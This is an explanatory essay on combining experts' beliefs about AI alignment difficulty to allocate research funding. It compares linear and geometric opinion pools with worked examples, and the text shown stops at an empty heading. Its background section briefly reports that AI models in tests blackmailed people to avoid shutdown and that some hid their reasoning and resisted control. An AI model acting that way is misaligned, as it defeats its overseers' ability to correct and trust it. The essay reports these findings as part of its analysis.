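# Pooling experts' divergent beliefs about the difficulty of AI alignment to decide what to fund

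## What do experts disagree about, and why must a funder combine their views?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this is. Some expect today's training methods, applied with care, to be nearly enough even for systems far more capable than people. Others doubt that any method will work and want companies to stop building such systems. Foundations and government agencies that fund safety research have to divide limited budgets among projects now, before this disagreement is resolved. How they combine the experts' conflicting advice can change which projects they fund.

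The difficulty of alignment is unknown largely because engineers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts an enormous number of internal settings until the system does well on the tasks it meets, and engineers learn how it behaves only afterwards. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, that is, of whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Pachocki thinks such a theory is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, researchers can only train systems and test them, and testing gets harder as the systems improve. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, compares the problem to chess, where a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

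Experts who share the same evidence still disagree about what it implies for future AI systems. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes a year in which simple remedies worked well. Most of the leading models of early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid shutdown. Anthropic, where Leike works, added some targeted training data, and from its September 2025 model onward this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero. Hubinger (2025), who also works at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models are pretty well aligned, but argues that researchers have not yet met the hard parts. These include overseeing a system whose work is too complex for people to check, and training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which rewards a system for gathering resources and power. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance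 of catastrophe from that kind of training at 20–25%, and it was still Hubinger's greatest worry nearly two years later. Leike grants much of this, saying that alignment work is still "on easy mode". The two disagree mainly about how far the success so far will extend to harder problems.

Others moved further. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early-2026 article in Transformer, reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, had lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. It also reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left a job in AI safety, seeing no point in more speculative alignment work. By November, the mood inside the largest companies was more pessimistic, and people still disagreed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two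 dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

More evidence may not resolve the disagreement soon. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, models are about equally likely to behave well whether alignment is hard or easy, so good behaviour is little evidence either way. Misbehaviour is more informative because it counts against the very easiest scenarios, but it doesn't show whether fixing it will take a modest remedy or a scientific revolution.

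### A scale from trivial to impossible

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the dispute a common scale by picturing difficulty as a spectrum marked with familiar projects. Building a steam engine is toward the easy end, the Apollo Moon programme is further up, and solving P versus NP, an open question about the limits of computation, is near the impossible end. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides the spectrum into ten levels and defines each by the technique that would suffice to align AI powerful enough to transform the world.

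At level 2, reinforcement learning from human feedback is enough. People rate a system's answers, and training pushes the system toward the answers they prefer. Researchers would need to do careful but fairly ordinary work, collecting feedback over a wide range of situations and fixing the cases it misses. By level 6, even the best ratings are not enough, because a system that understands what its raters want can supply it while pursuing something else. Researchers would then need interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to catch signs of deception that its behaviour does not show. At level 8, a system's abilities increase so suddenly that experiments on weaker systems don't show how stronger ones will behave, and people would need a theory of how AI generalizes before building such a system. At level 10, aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle.

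The levels are ordered by difficulty but not evenly spaced. Martin suspects a big jump in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and another between 7 and 8, so a step near the top may add far more difficulty than a step near the bottom. The order is also a judgement, and Martin allows that interpretability could be easier to achieve than some of the oversight methods ranked below it.

Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes, and of what kind, to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. Experts disagree partly about what counts as reliable enough. A technique might have to work for systems of any intelligence, or only for a system good enough to help with the rest of the job. Leike takes the second view. He thinks people need only align an AI researcher about as able as themselves, which can then work on aligning superintelligence. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024),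 a sequel to Martin's article, argues that opinions about the target and opinions about the technique are correlated. People who think alignment is hard worry more about other developers' unaligned systems, so they want friendly AI to take more drastic defensive action, and AI capable of such action is harder to align. The article therefore predicts that views will fall into two camps, though it presents this observation as an impression and cites no survey.

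### What difficulty means for a funder

A grant can achieve nothing if it funds work aimed at the wrong level of difficulty. If human feedback is enough to align AI, a theory built for level 8 is unnecessary. But if the difficulty is at level 8, better human feedback won't align the systems that matter. Martin points out that it may also do harm, because it makes AI more useful and easier to sell while hiding the underlying fault. The harm is smaller if companies would have perfected the method anyway for commercial reasons.

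Beliefs about how hard alignment is affect where people think effort should go. In a reply to Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso says that Anthropic's researchers should continue their alignment work, since current investment seems to be working, but that everyone else "should go do something else". *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) guesses that the work is only 10–20% complete and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. It adds that clear evidence of a problem on the scale of the Apollo program would strongly motivate a dramatic increase in funding.

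A British agency applied the same logic to public money, though the belief in question was about AI's capabilities, not alignment. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI skills that its Safeguarded AI programme needed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple, who runs the programme, came to expect many of those skills to arrive soon without the agency's help. ARIA stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed and turned to a broader set of tools for mathematically checking software and other systems.

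Funding makes little difference where the outcome is nearly certain. Anthropic's statement describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and the company expects safety research to matter most in the intermediate ones. In the optimistic scenarios, catastrophe is unlikely whatever anyone does. In the pessimistic ones, research is unlikely to reduce the risk much, and its best use is to gather evidence that would persuade the world to stop. Experts disagree about how wide the intermediate range is. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote in a passage quoted by Transformer that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", which would make funding valuable across much of the range of difficulty.

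Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, offers a simple model of what extra money buys. A problem has a threshold: spending below it achieves nothing, and spending that reaches it solves the problem. Nobody knows where the threshold is, only that it lies somewhere between a low figure x and a high figure y, with every doubling in between equally likely to contain it. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

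log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If a problem will cost between $100 million and $1 trillion to solve, increasing funding from $1 billion to $2 billion raises the chance of success by log 2 / log 10,000, or 7.5 percentage points. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion adds the same 7.5 points at a hundred times the price. These are diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar achieves less than the one before. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* makes the same point about staffing, saying that 500 alignment researchers would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have.

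The model also shows how a funder can go wrong by pretending to know the difficulty. A funder sure that the problem will take exactly $1.5 billion to solve would think the second billion was worth the whole value of the solution. Under the wide range above, it is worth 7.5% of that value. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* concludes that extra effort is worth the value of solving the problem multiplied by the chance that this effort makes the difference between solving it and not. That chance is usually smaller when the funder is more uncertain. The model leaves out partial success, which has some value in real research, and assumes that the problem can be solved. For a problem that may be impossible, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the result by the probability that it is possible.

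### From beliefs to a budget

A funder does not know how difficult alignment is, so it has to work with probabilities. A belief distribution is one person's probabilities for all the levels of difficulty, which add up to 100%. A peak is a level the person finds more probable than the levels on either side. A distribution with one peak is unimodal, and one with two is bimodal. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* sketches four examples. The view it associates with many AI companies peaks at the easy levels but keeps some probability for extreme difficulty. A second view spreads its probability more evenly and puts more on the middle levels. A third, common among advocates of a pause in AI development, puts most of its probability on the hard levels. Some alignment researchers hold a fourth, bimodal view, which supports both improving near-term methods and funding theory aimed at very hard alignment.

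One heuristic for turning such beliefs into a budget is to divide effort among difficulty levels in proportion to their probability. Someone who is 60% sure that alignment is hard would put 60% of the effort into methods for that case. This is appealing as insurance because every plausible difficulty level gets some work. It also follows from the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's model. Suppose that a programme can succeed only in one range of difficulty, which has probability p, and that within that range each doubling of its money adds the same amount to its chance of success. If the programme already has m dollars, the expected value of one more is proportional to p/m. A funder therefore gains by moving money from programmes with a low p/m to those with a high one until the ratio is equal everywhere. A programme whose range is twice as probable then has twice the money.

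The result depends on diminishing returns. Without them, the whole budget should go to the programme with the best odds. The heuristic also applies to everyone's combined spending, so a funder who finds companies already spending heavily on human feedback should give that work less than its share and fill gaps elsewhere. Olah's advice, as Martin relates it, was to advance any method just beyond what people already work on, but according to the sequel, this suits people who think easy worlds are likely. Someone who expects a hard world may do better to start with the techniques for higher levels, even though progress there takes more resources. Personal skill also matters, because a researcher who can contribute only to easier problems adds nothing by moving to the hardest.

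### Two camps and three programmes

Suppose a funder is weighing experts' beliefs about the difficulty of alignment, measured from 0 (trivial) to 10 (practically impossible). The experts form two camps, with similar belief distributions within each camp. Camp A's beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Camp B's curve has the same width but is centred at 7. Camp A therefore puts about two thirds of its probability between 2 and 4, and Camp B puts the same share between 6 and 8, so both camps are fairly confident and their beliefs barely overlap.

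The funder can support three programmes. The easy-world programme, which might refine human feedback, pays off only if difficulty is below 4. The middle programme, which might use AI to help people oversee other AI, pays off only between 4 and 6. The hard-world programme, which might develop basic theory, pays off only above 6. In camp A's distribution, 4 is one standard deviation above the centre and 6 is three above, so the probability that each programme pays off can be found from a standard normal table.

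| Programme | Pays off if difficulty is | Camp A's probability | Camp B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-world | below 4 | 84.1% | 0.1% |
| Middle | between 4 and 6 | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Hard-world | above 6 | 0.1% | 84.1% |

Because of rounding, the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. In the example, a programme that misses its range only wastes money, whereas a real one can also do harm. The example also treats the distance between levels as meaningful, which Martin's scale does not. Stretching part of the scale would not change any probability in the table, because the chance that difficulty lies below level 4 does not depend on how far level 4 is from level 5. It can, however, change the shape of a curve, including how many peaks it has.

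A funder who used the proportional heuristic and listened only to camp A would put about $84 of every $100 into the easy-world programme, $16 into the middle one and almost nothing into the hard-world one. A funder who listened only to camp B would do the reverse. Funders must still choose whose probabilities to use, and most have no way to tell which camp is right. Each expert or camp receives a weight, which is its share of influence, and the weights add up to 1. Following only one camp is therefore also a choice of weights, with 1 for that camp and 0 for the other. A funder who respects both camps might give each a weight of one half.

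Even after fixing the weights, the funder must decide how to average the distributions and whether to average them at all. A linear pool takes their weighted arithmetic average, while a geometric pool uses the geometric average. The linear pool can keep both camps' peaks where the geometric pool produces a single peak at 5, a level that both camps think improbable, so the choice can affect how much the middle programme receives. Instead of averaging, the funder could give each camp part of the money to spend according to its own beliefs. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, similarly divides its giving among what it calls worldviews, or sets of debatable beliefs.

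## How do the two ways of averaging reshape single-peaked views?

Camp A's beliefs have a single peak at level 3, and camp B's have one at level 7. Combined, they can have two peaks, a flat top or one peak halfway between. The outcome depends on the averaging formula, how far apart the camps are, and the shape of each camp's curve. Statisticians have proposed many formulas, and Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues conclude in their survey *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that none is universally accepted or best in every case.

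Each camp's curve is a probability density. The area under the curve between two levels, not its height, is the probability that difficulty lies between them, and the total area is 1. In the formulas below, a(x) and b(x) are the heights of camp A's and camp B's curves at level x, w is camp A's weight, and 1 − w is camp B's.

### The linear pool

The linear pool multiplies each curve by its camp's weight and adds the results:

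L(x) = w·a(x) + (1 − w)·b(x).

If the weights are equal, the pool is about 0.20 high at level 3, because camp A's curve is 0.399 high there and camp B's is almost zero. By symmetry, the pool has the same height at level 7. Level 5 is two standard deviations from both centres, so each camp's curve is 0.054 high there, and so is the pool. The pool therefore has peaks near 3 and 7, with a valley at 5 about 27% as high as the peaks.

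The pool's mean is 5, the weighted average of the camps' means. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average variance within the camps plus the average squared distance between each camp's mean and the pool's mean. Here that is 1 + 2² = 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.2. Disagreement between the camps accounts for four fifths of the pooled variance, and each camp's uncertainty about its own view accounts for the rest.

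Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, explain that linear pools are "very often multi-modal" because they describe a two-stage lottery, which first picks a source at random according to the weights and then draws a value from that source's distribution. In the example, a coin toss decides which camp is right, and difficulty then comes out somewhere near 3 or somewhere near 7. Koliander and colleagues also interpret each weight as the probability that the source has the correct model. Allard and colleagues think the lottery describes their own field poorly, because each source there usually has partial information about the same piece of ground. A funder might likewise see the camps either as rival theories or as sources that each have part of the information, and this matters for choosing between the two averages.

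### The geometric pool

The geometric pool multiplies the curves together after raising each to the power of its weight:

G(x) = c·a(x)^w·b(x)^(1 − w).

The constant c rescales the result so that its total area is 1. With equal weights, the formula takes the square root of the two curves' product. Before rescaling, this gives the square root of 0.399 × 0.00013, or about 0.007, at level 3. At level 5 both curves are 0.054 high, so their geometric average is also 0.054. The geometric average is therefore about seven times as high at level 5 as at the level either camp considers most likely.

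The whole shape follows from a line of algebra. The height of a normal curve with standard deviation 1 is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from its centre. Multiplying two such curves and taking the square root averages their exponents, and

[(x − 3)² + (x − 7)²] / 4 = (x − 5)²/2 + 2.

The term containing x is the exponent of a normal curve centred at 5 with standard deviation 1. The remaining 2 lowers the whole curve by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the constant c cancels this. So the geometric pool is a normal distribution centred at 5, with the same standard deviation as each camp's distribution.

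The two formulas give the three programmes very different prospects.

| Programme | Pays off if difficulty is | Camp A | Camp B | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-world | below 4 | 84.1% | 0.1% | 42.1% | 15.9% |
| Middle | between 4 and 6 | 15.7% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 68.3% |
| Hard-world | above 6 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 42.1% | 15.9% |

A funder using the proportional heuristic would give the middle programme $16 of every $100 under the linear pool and $68 under the geometric pool. The geometric pool's figure is 68%, even though both camps put the probability at 16%, because this pool gives most weight to levels that neither camp thinks very improbable. Camp A's curve is about 3,000 times lower at level 7 than at its peak, but only about seven times lower at level 5. Camp B's curve falls in the same way in the other direction. The geometric pool therefore peaks at level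 5, although neither camp expects the answer to be there.

Multiplication also lets one camp rule out difficulty levels for everyone. If camp A gave zero probability to difficulty above 6, the geometric pool would too, even if camp A's weight were only 1%. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, list this among the method's known limitations. If each camp ruled out everything the other thought possible, the geometric pool would be undefined. Allard and colleagues suggest avoiding this by keeping every probability between, for example, 0.001 and 0.999.

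### When a linear pool has two peaks

A linear pool of two camps with different centres can still have a single peak. Human height is an example, although statistics textbooks long used it as their standard example of a bimodal distribution because men and women have different averages. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, checked the textbook claim against survey data on Americans in their twenties. Men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.8. An equal mixture of two normal curves with these means and standard deviations has one peak, because the means are 5.2 inches apart and two peaks would require a gap of about 6.1.

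The average of two normal curves with equal weights and equal spreads has two peaks if and only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Schilling and colleagues trace this result to Helguerro in 1904 and give a short proof. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward farther out. If the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upward at the midpoint between them, and so does their average. The average's slope there is zero by symmetry, so the midpoint is the bottom of a valley. If the centres are closer together, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, which is then a peak. It is the only one, because any others would come in symmetric pairs, and the average of two normal curves on one scale never has more than two peaks.

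Calculus gives the same answer. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Model* (2016) places the centres at −a and a, each with standard deviation 1, and calculates the mixture's second derivative at zero, which measures how the curve bends there. This is proportional to a² − 1, so the curve has a valley at zero when a is greater than 1 and a peak when a is smaller. When a is exactly 1, the centres are two standard deviations apart, the second derivative is zero, and the curve has a single peak with a flat top. *Adult heights and mixture distributions* adds that the top stays nearly flat when the distance is close to two standard deviations.

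Camps A and B are four standard deviations apart, twice the threshold for two peaks. If they kept their centres at 3 and 7 but were less sure, with standard deviations of 2 instead of 1, the peaks would merge into a flat top. Two peaks therefore reflect confidence as well as disagreement. Just past the threshold, the valley between the peaks is very shallow. It is 87% as high as the peaks when the centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart, and 64% when they are 3 apart.

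Real data can also show two peaks by chance. Schilling and colleagues describe a photograph, published in 1914, of 175 college students standing in ranks by height. The ranks seem to form two peaks, although all the students were men.

### Unequal weights

A funder who trusts one camp more than the other needs a more general condition. Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, review the history. Eisenberger was among the first to publish explicit conditions, in 1964. If the centres are close enough, there is one peak whatever the weights, and if they are far enough apart, there are two unless one weight is close to zero. Behboodian followed with a formula for curves with the same standard deviation σ. It guarantees a single peak whenever the distance between the centres is no more than

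2σ·√(1 + |ln w − ln(1 − w)| / 2).

With equal weights, the logarithms cancel, leaving the two-standard-deviation rule. For camps A and B, the formula guarantees a single peak only if one camp's weight is below about 0.25%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a pool that fails it may still have only one peak.

Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, give the exact weights at which the pool changes between one peak and two. The calculation starts with t(1 − t)D² = 1, where D is the distance between the camps' centres in standard deviations and t is the fraction of the way from camp A's centre to camp B's. For D = 4, the solutions are t = 0.067 and t = 0.933, which here correspond to levels 3.27 and 6.73. The weights that make the pool's slope zero at those points are 1.3% and 98.7%, and the pool has two peaks for every weight in between. A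 funder would have to give one camp almost no weight to remove its peak, although a camp with little weight has a correspondingly low peak.

*Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) offers a quicker test. Two peaks are certain if the smaller weight multiplied by e^(D²/8) is at least 1, so camps A and B pass if the smaller weight is at least 13.5%. The weights matter much more when the camps are closer together. If the camps are three standard deviations apart, the second peak disappears once the smaller weight falls below about 20%.

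If the camps also differ in how confident they are, their centres must be roughly the sum of their standard deviations apart, rather than twice the common one, for the average to have two peaks. Schilling and colleagues find that when the spreads are roughly similar, no choice of weights produces two peaks if the centres are much closer than that sum. Most weights require a somewhat larger gap. With a 60–40 split and equal spreads, the centres must be 1.22 times the sum apart.

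### How several camps make a plateau

Some experts may fall between the two camps. Suppose a third camp, as confident as the others, is centred at 5, and the funder weights all three equally. The third camp fills the gap between the two peaks, so the linear pool now has a single, very broad peak at 5. Its height varies by less than 5% between levels 3.5 and 6.5. Each of the three programmes has almost exactly a one-in-three chance of proving useful.

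Adding more camps at the same spacing makes the plateau longer. With five equally weighted camps at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the height of the pool varies by less than 4% from level 2 to level 8. Faint ripples remain, but the top looks flat on a graph because the falling side of one camp's curve almost exactly offsets the rising side of the next. The top is flat only if the camps are close together relative to their spreads. In a long row of normal camps two standard deviations apart, the peaks are only 1.4% above the average height. At a spacing of three standard deviations, they are 22% above it, and the camps appear as separate hills.

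Triangular beliefs can make the top perfectly flat even with two camps. Schilling and colleagues point out that if each triangle's base extends past the other's peak, then between the peaks one triangle falls and the other rises, both in straight lines, so their sum is also a straight line. If the triangles have the same shape and weight, the slopes cancel and the line is level. For example, two camps with peaks at 4 and 6, each giving some probability to levels up to three steps from its peak, would produce a level stretch from 4 to 6.

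A funder therefore can't infer what individual experts think from a plateau in the linear pool. Each expert might be confident about a different level, or they might all be equally unsure across the whole range. Counting peaks is also a poor way to count the camps. Améndola and colleagues report a proof that a mixture of k normal curves on one scale has at most k peaks, but it can easily have fewer.

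### Why the geometric pool usually has one peak

The geometric pool of camps A and B has one peak however far apart the camps are, because the pool is log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm bends downward or runs straight everywhere. Such a density cannot have a valley between two peaks, because its logarithm would have to bend upward at the bottom of the valley.

Taking logarithms turns the geometric pool into an ordinary average:

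ln G(x) = ln c + w·ln a(x) + (1 − w)·ln b(x).

A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward. The geometric pool takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the camps' densities, so if both densities are log-concave, the pool is too, and it has a single peak or flat top. Carvalho and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, geometric pooling is the only method that always preserves log-concavity. Linear pooling can fail to preserve it because it averages the densities themselves.

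Many familiar distributions are log-concave. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a multidimensional log-concave density* (2008) lists the normal, the logistic, the Laplace and many of the gamma and beta distributions. Beta distributions suit bounded scales, like the one from 0 to 10.

For normal views, the width of the geometric pool does not depend on how far apart the camps are. The distance between them appears only in a constant factor, which rescaling removes. If both standard deviations stay at 1 and the centres move outward from 5, the linear pool widens while the geometric pool keeps the same width.

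| Camp centres | Shape of linear pool | Linear pool's standard deviation | Chance of 4 to 6, linear | Chance of 4 to 6, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | one peak | 1.0 | 68% | 68% |
| 4 and 6 | one peak, flat top | 1.4 | 48% | 68% |
| 3.5 and 6.5 | two peaks, valley 64% as high | 1.8 | 30% | 68% |
| 3 and 7 | two peaks, valley 27% as high | 2.2 | 16% | 68% |

Under the geometric pool, a funder would be just as sure of the answer when the camps contradict each other as when they agree, because the pool's width depends only on how uncertain each camp is. If both camps' standard deviations doubled, the pool's would double too.

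The camps' confidence also affects where the geometric pool peaks. In the formula that Koliander and colleagues give for normal curves, each camp's mean counts in proportion to the camp's weight divided by its variance. If camp B became less sure and its standard deviation rose to 2, with the weights still equal, the geometric pool would centre on 3.8 instead of 5, while the mean of the linear pool would stay at 5. Camp A gains influence in the geometric pool by being more certain, whether or not it has good reason to be.

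### How heavy tails bring back the second peak

The single peak is not guaranteed for beliefs with heavy tails, which leave substantial probability for difficulty levels far from the centre. *Recent progress in log-concave density estimation* (2017) describes log-concave densities as having one peak and tails that shrink exponentially. The Cauchy distribution also has one peak, but its tails shrink much more slowly, so it is not log-concave. With a scale of 1, its density at distance d from the centre is proportional to 1/(1 + d²).

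Suppose two camps have Cauchy beliefs with this scale, centred at −a and a. With equal weights, their geometric pool is proportional to one over the square root of

(1 + (x − a)²)(1 + (x + a)²) = x⁴ + 2(1 − a²)x² + (1 + a²)².

The pool is highest where this expression is smallest. If a is 1 or less, no term falls as x moves away from zero, so the only peak is in the middle. If a exceeds 1, the x² term is negative and the expression is smallest where x² = a² − 1, so the pool has two peaks, at plus and minus √(a² − 1). For camps centred at 3 and 7, a is 2, which puts the peaks at about 3.3 and 6.7. The valley at 5 is 80% as high as the peaks, which makes it far shallower than the valley in a linear pool.

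The difference comes from how quickly each camp's belief weakens with distance. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance, so being very far from one camp lowers the pooled density more than being moderately far from both, and the pool peaks in the middle. With Cauchy beliefs, the logarithm falls more and more slowly, so once a level is far from a camp, going farther lowers the pooled density only a little. The pool is then highest close to one camp or the other.

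The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp point at its centre and exponential tails, is on the boundary. Its logarithm falls in proportion to distance from the centre. Between 3 and 7, each step away from camp A's centre is an equal step towards camp B's, so the total distance to the two centres stays constant and the geometric pool is flat.

| Both camps' beliefs (scale 1, centred at 3 and 7) | Each camp's chance of 4 to 6 | Shape of geometric pool | Geometric pool's chance of 4 to 6 |
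|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16% | one peak at 5 | 68% |
| Laplace | 16% | flat from 3 to 7 | 33% |
| Cauchy | 15% | peaks at 3.3 and 6.7 | 21% |

These figures ignore the ends of the difficulty scale. Each camp gives the middle range about the same probability in all three cases, and so does the linear pool. The geometric pool's figure varies more than threefold, because it depends on how improbable each camp considers the level the other thinks most likely, compared with its own. Camps with normal distributions consider that level 3,000 times less probable, and camps with Cauchy distributions only 17 times. A funder who wants to use a geometric pool would have to ask experts about the levels they think least likely.

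Koliander and colleagues describe Hölder pooling, a family of formulas that links the two pools. It raises each density to a power α, takes the weighted arithmetic average, raises the result to the power 1/α and rescales. Setting α to 1 gives the linear pool, and letting α approach 0 gives the geometric pool. In their plots for two normal curves five standard deviations apart, the separate peaks weaken as α falls.

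The two-standard-deviation rule gives the value of α at which the average of camps A and B stops having two peaks. Raising a normal curve with standard deviation 1 to the power α gives a curve with the shape of a normal with standard deviation 1/√α. The camps are 4 apart, so the average has two peaks only if 4 is greater than 2/√α, which means α must be greater than 1/4. The average therefore has two peaks at α = 1, a flat top at α = 1/4 and a single peak in the middle as α approaches 0.

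### Grouping levels before or after averaging

To judge the hard-world programme, a funder needs only the chance that difficulty exceeds 6, not a whole distribution. It could pool the camps' full distributions and calculate that chance from the result, or ask each camp for the chance and average the answers.

The linear pool gives the same result whether we average the curves before or after reducing them to the probability of a value above 6. Camp A's 0.1% and camp B's 84.1% average to 42%, which is also the area above 6 under the pooled curve. Allard and colleagues note that linear pooling is the only method for which this is always true of this kind of simplification.

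With geometric averaging, the result depends heavily on whether we pool the camps' full distributions or only their probabilities that difficulty exceeds 6. Pooling the distributions gives a probability of 16%. The usual way to average single probabilities geometrically is to use odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Camp A's odds are about 1 to 740, or 0.00135, and Camp B's are 5.3 to 1. The square root of their product is 0.085, which corresponds to a probability of 8%. The same two camps with the same weights therefore give the hard-world programme a 42% chance of proving worthwhile under arithmetic averaging, and either 16% or 8% under geometric averaging.

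The 8% figure is also inconsistent with the method's answers for the other two programmes. By symmetry, the easy-world programme also gets 8%. Both camps give the middle programme 15.7%, so averaging their odds leaves it at 15.7%. Exactly one of the three ranges must contain the true difficulty, so the three answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 31%. Pooling the three ranges together and rescaling to a total of 100% gives 15%, 70% and 15%. This is close to the result from the full curves but not identical, because dividing the scale into ranges loses some detail.

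Alex Mennen found the same problem in an example with three experts and three outcomes, which *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses. Mennen counts it against geometric pooling. The article instead attributes the problem to grouping several outcomes together as "not A", because the effect of evidence on such a group depends on how likely each outcome in it was initially. In a comment on the article, Mennen replies that the inconsistency comes entirely from experts' disagreement about what would happen if A were false.

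Camps A and B disagree in this way. If difficulty is not above 6, camp A expects it to be near 3, while camp B expects it to be just below 6. Both count as the same answer when the question is only whether difficulty is above 6. That makes the camps seem to agree more about "not above 6" than they do, so the odds method gives it too much probability. Their full curves overlap little below 6. A funder who uses geometric averages must therefore decide how finely to divide the scale before pooling. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* recommends care about this choice but gives no rule for making it.

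### Peaks depend on the scale

Stretching part of the difficulty scale lowers the probability density there without changing any probabilities. If that part becomes three times as long, the same probability is spread over three times the distance, so the density is a third as high.

With both kinds of pool, pooling first and then changing the scale in this way gives the same result as changing the scale first and then pooling. Mennen's comment shows this for the geometric pool. At each level, the new scale divides every expert's density by the same factor, and because the weights add up to 1, it divides the geometric average by that factor too. The same holds for the linear pool, since dividing every term in a sum by a number divides the sum by that number.

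The peaks can still move, appear or disappear when the scale changes. A funder might prefer to measure difficulty by the amount of work alignment requires. Suppose each level takes twice as much work as the one below. High levels then cover much longer stretches of the new scale, which lowers the density there. The linear pool of camps A and B still has two peaks on this scale, but the harder camp's is much lower. If each level takes four times as much work instead, the harder camp's peak disappears. The chance that difficulty exceeds level 6 is still 42%, and the case for the hard-world programme hasn't changed.

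A new scale can just as easily create peaks. Suppose levels near 5 are much farther apart than the rest, similar to what Martin suspects of the step from 5 to 6. A new scale might triple the distances around level 5, lengthen them by about a quarter around levels 4 and 6, and barely change them farther out. The geometric pool's density would fall from 0.40 to 0.13 at level 5, but only from 0.24 to 0.19 at levels 4 and 6. The pool would then have two peaks instead of one, although the chance of a difficulty between 4 and 6 would still be 68%.

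## Which average should a funder use to choose grants?

With camps A and B weighted equally, the middle programme has a 16% chance of paying off under the linear pool and a 68% chance under the geometric pool. A funder can't tell from the curves alone which figure to believe. To choose between pools, statisticians and philosophers list the properties a sensible pool should have and work out which formulas have them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) survey the results. No averaging formula has every property on the usual lists, so a funder has to decide which missing properties would harm its grantmaking most.

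### Grouping the outcomes

Regrouping the outcomes leaves the linear pool's probabilities unchanged but can change the geometric pool's. Dietrich and List see the linear pool's consistency as a protection against manipulation. For example, adding hail to the list of questions can't change the linear pool's probability of snow. If a funder uses a geometric pool, whoever drafts the survey has some influence over which grants look good, because they choose how to group the outcomes.

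Suppose the pooled probability of each range of difficulty depends only on the camps' probabilities for that range. If the pool also keeps any distribution that all the camps share, and there are at least three possible outcomes, then the pool must be linear. Elkin and Pettigrew give a short proof. The pooled probability of "easy or middle" must equal the pooled probability of "easy" plus that of "middle", so the formula must give the same total whether the funder adds the probabilities before or after pooling. Only a weighted sum does that. The weights must add up to 1 because the pool keeps any view that all the camps share.

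A drawback of linear pooling is that each expert has a single weight for everything. A funder might like to trust one expert more about easy worlds and another more about hard ones, but Dietrich and List point out that the pooled probabilities might then no longer add up to 100%. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) objects that fixed weights also waste information. In its example, someone who consults two professors adds a question about whether Richard Nixon was an extraterrestrial, planning to ignore any professor who gives this a positive probability. If the weights are fixed in advance, the linear pool of the professors' other answers stays the same even if one of them fails this test. A funder can avoid this problem by reading all the answers before setting the weights.

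### One expert's veto

If one expert gives a possibility zero probability, a geometric pool does too, whatever the other experts believe. Dietrich and List therefore require every expert to give every possibility some probability. But a tiny probability has nearly the same effect as a zero. Suppose one expert gives a programme a 50% chance of being useful and another gives it 1%. Averaging their odds geometrically gives 9%. If the second expert says 0.01% instead, the result falls to 1%, while the linear average falls only from 25.5% to 25.0%.

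A funder who uses the geometric pool relies on experts to tell one chance in a hundred from one in ten thousand. Few people could do this for a question as unfamiliar as alignment difficulty, and an expert who dislikes a programme could block its funding by understating its chance of success. This power to veto is useful when an expert knows that something is impossible. If one adviser has found a proof that a method can't work, a linear pool that weights two advisers equally still gives the method half the other adviser's probability of success.

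### When new evidence arrives

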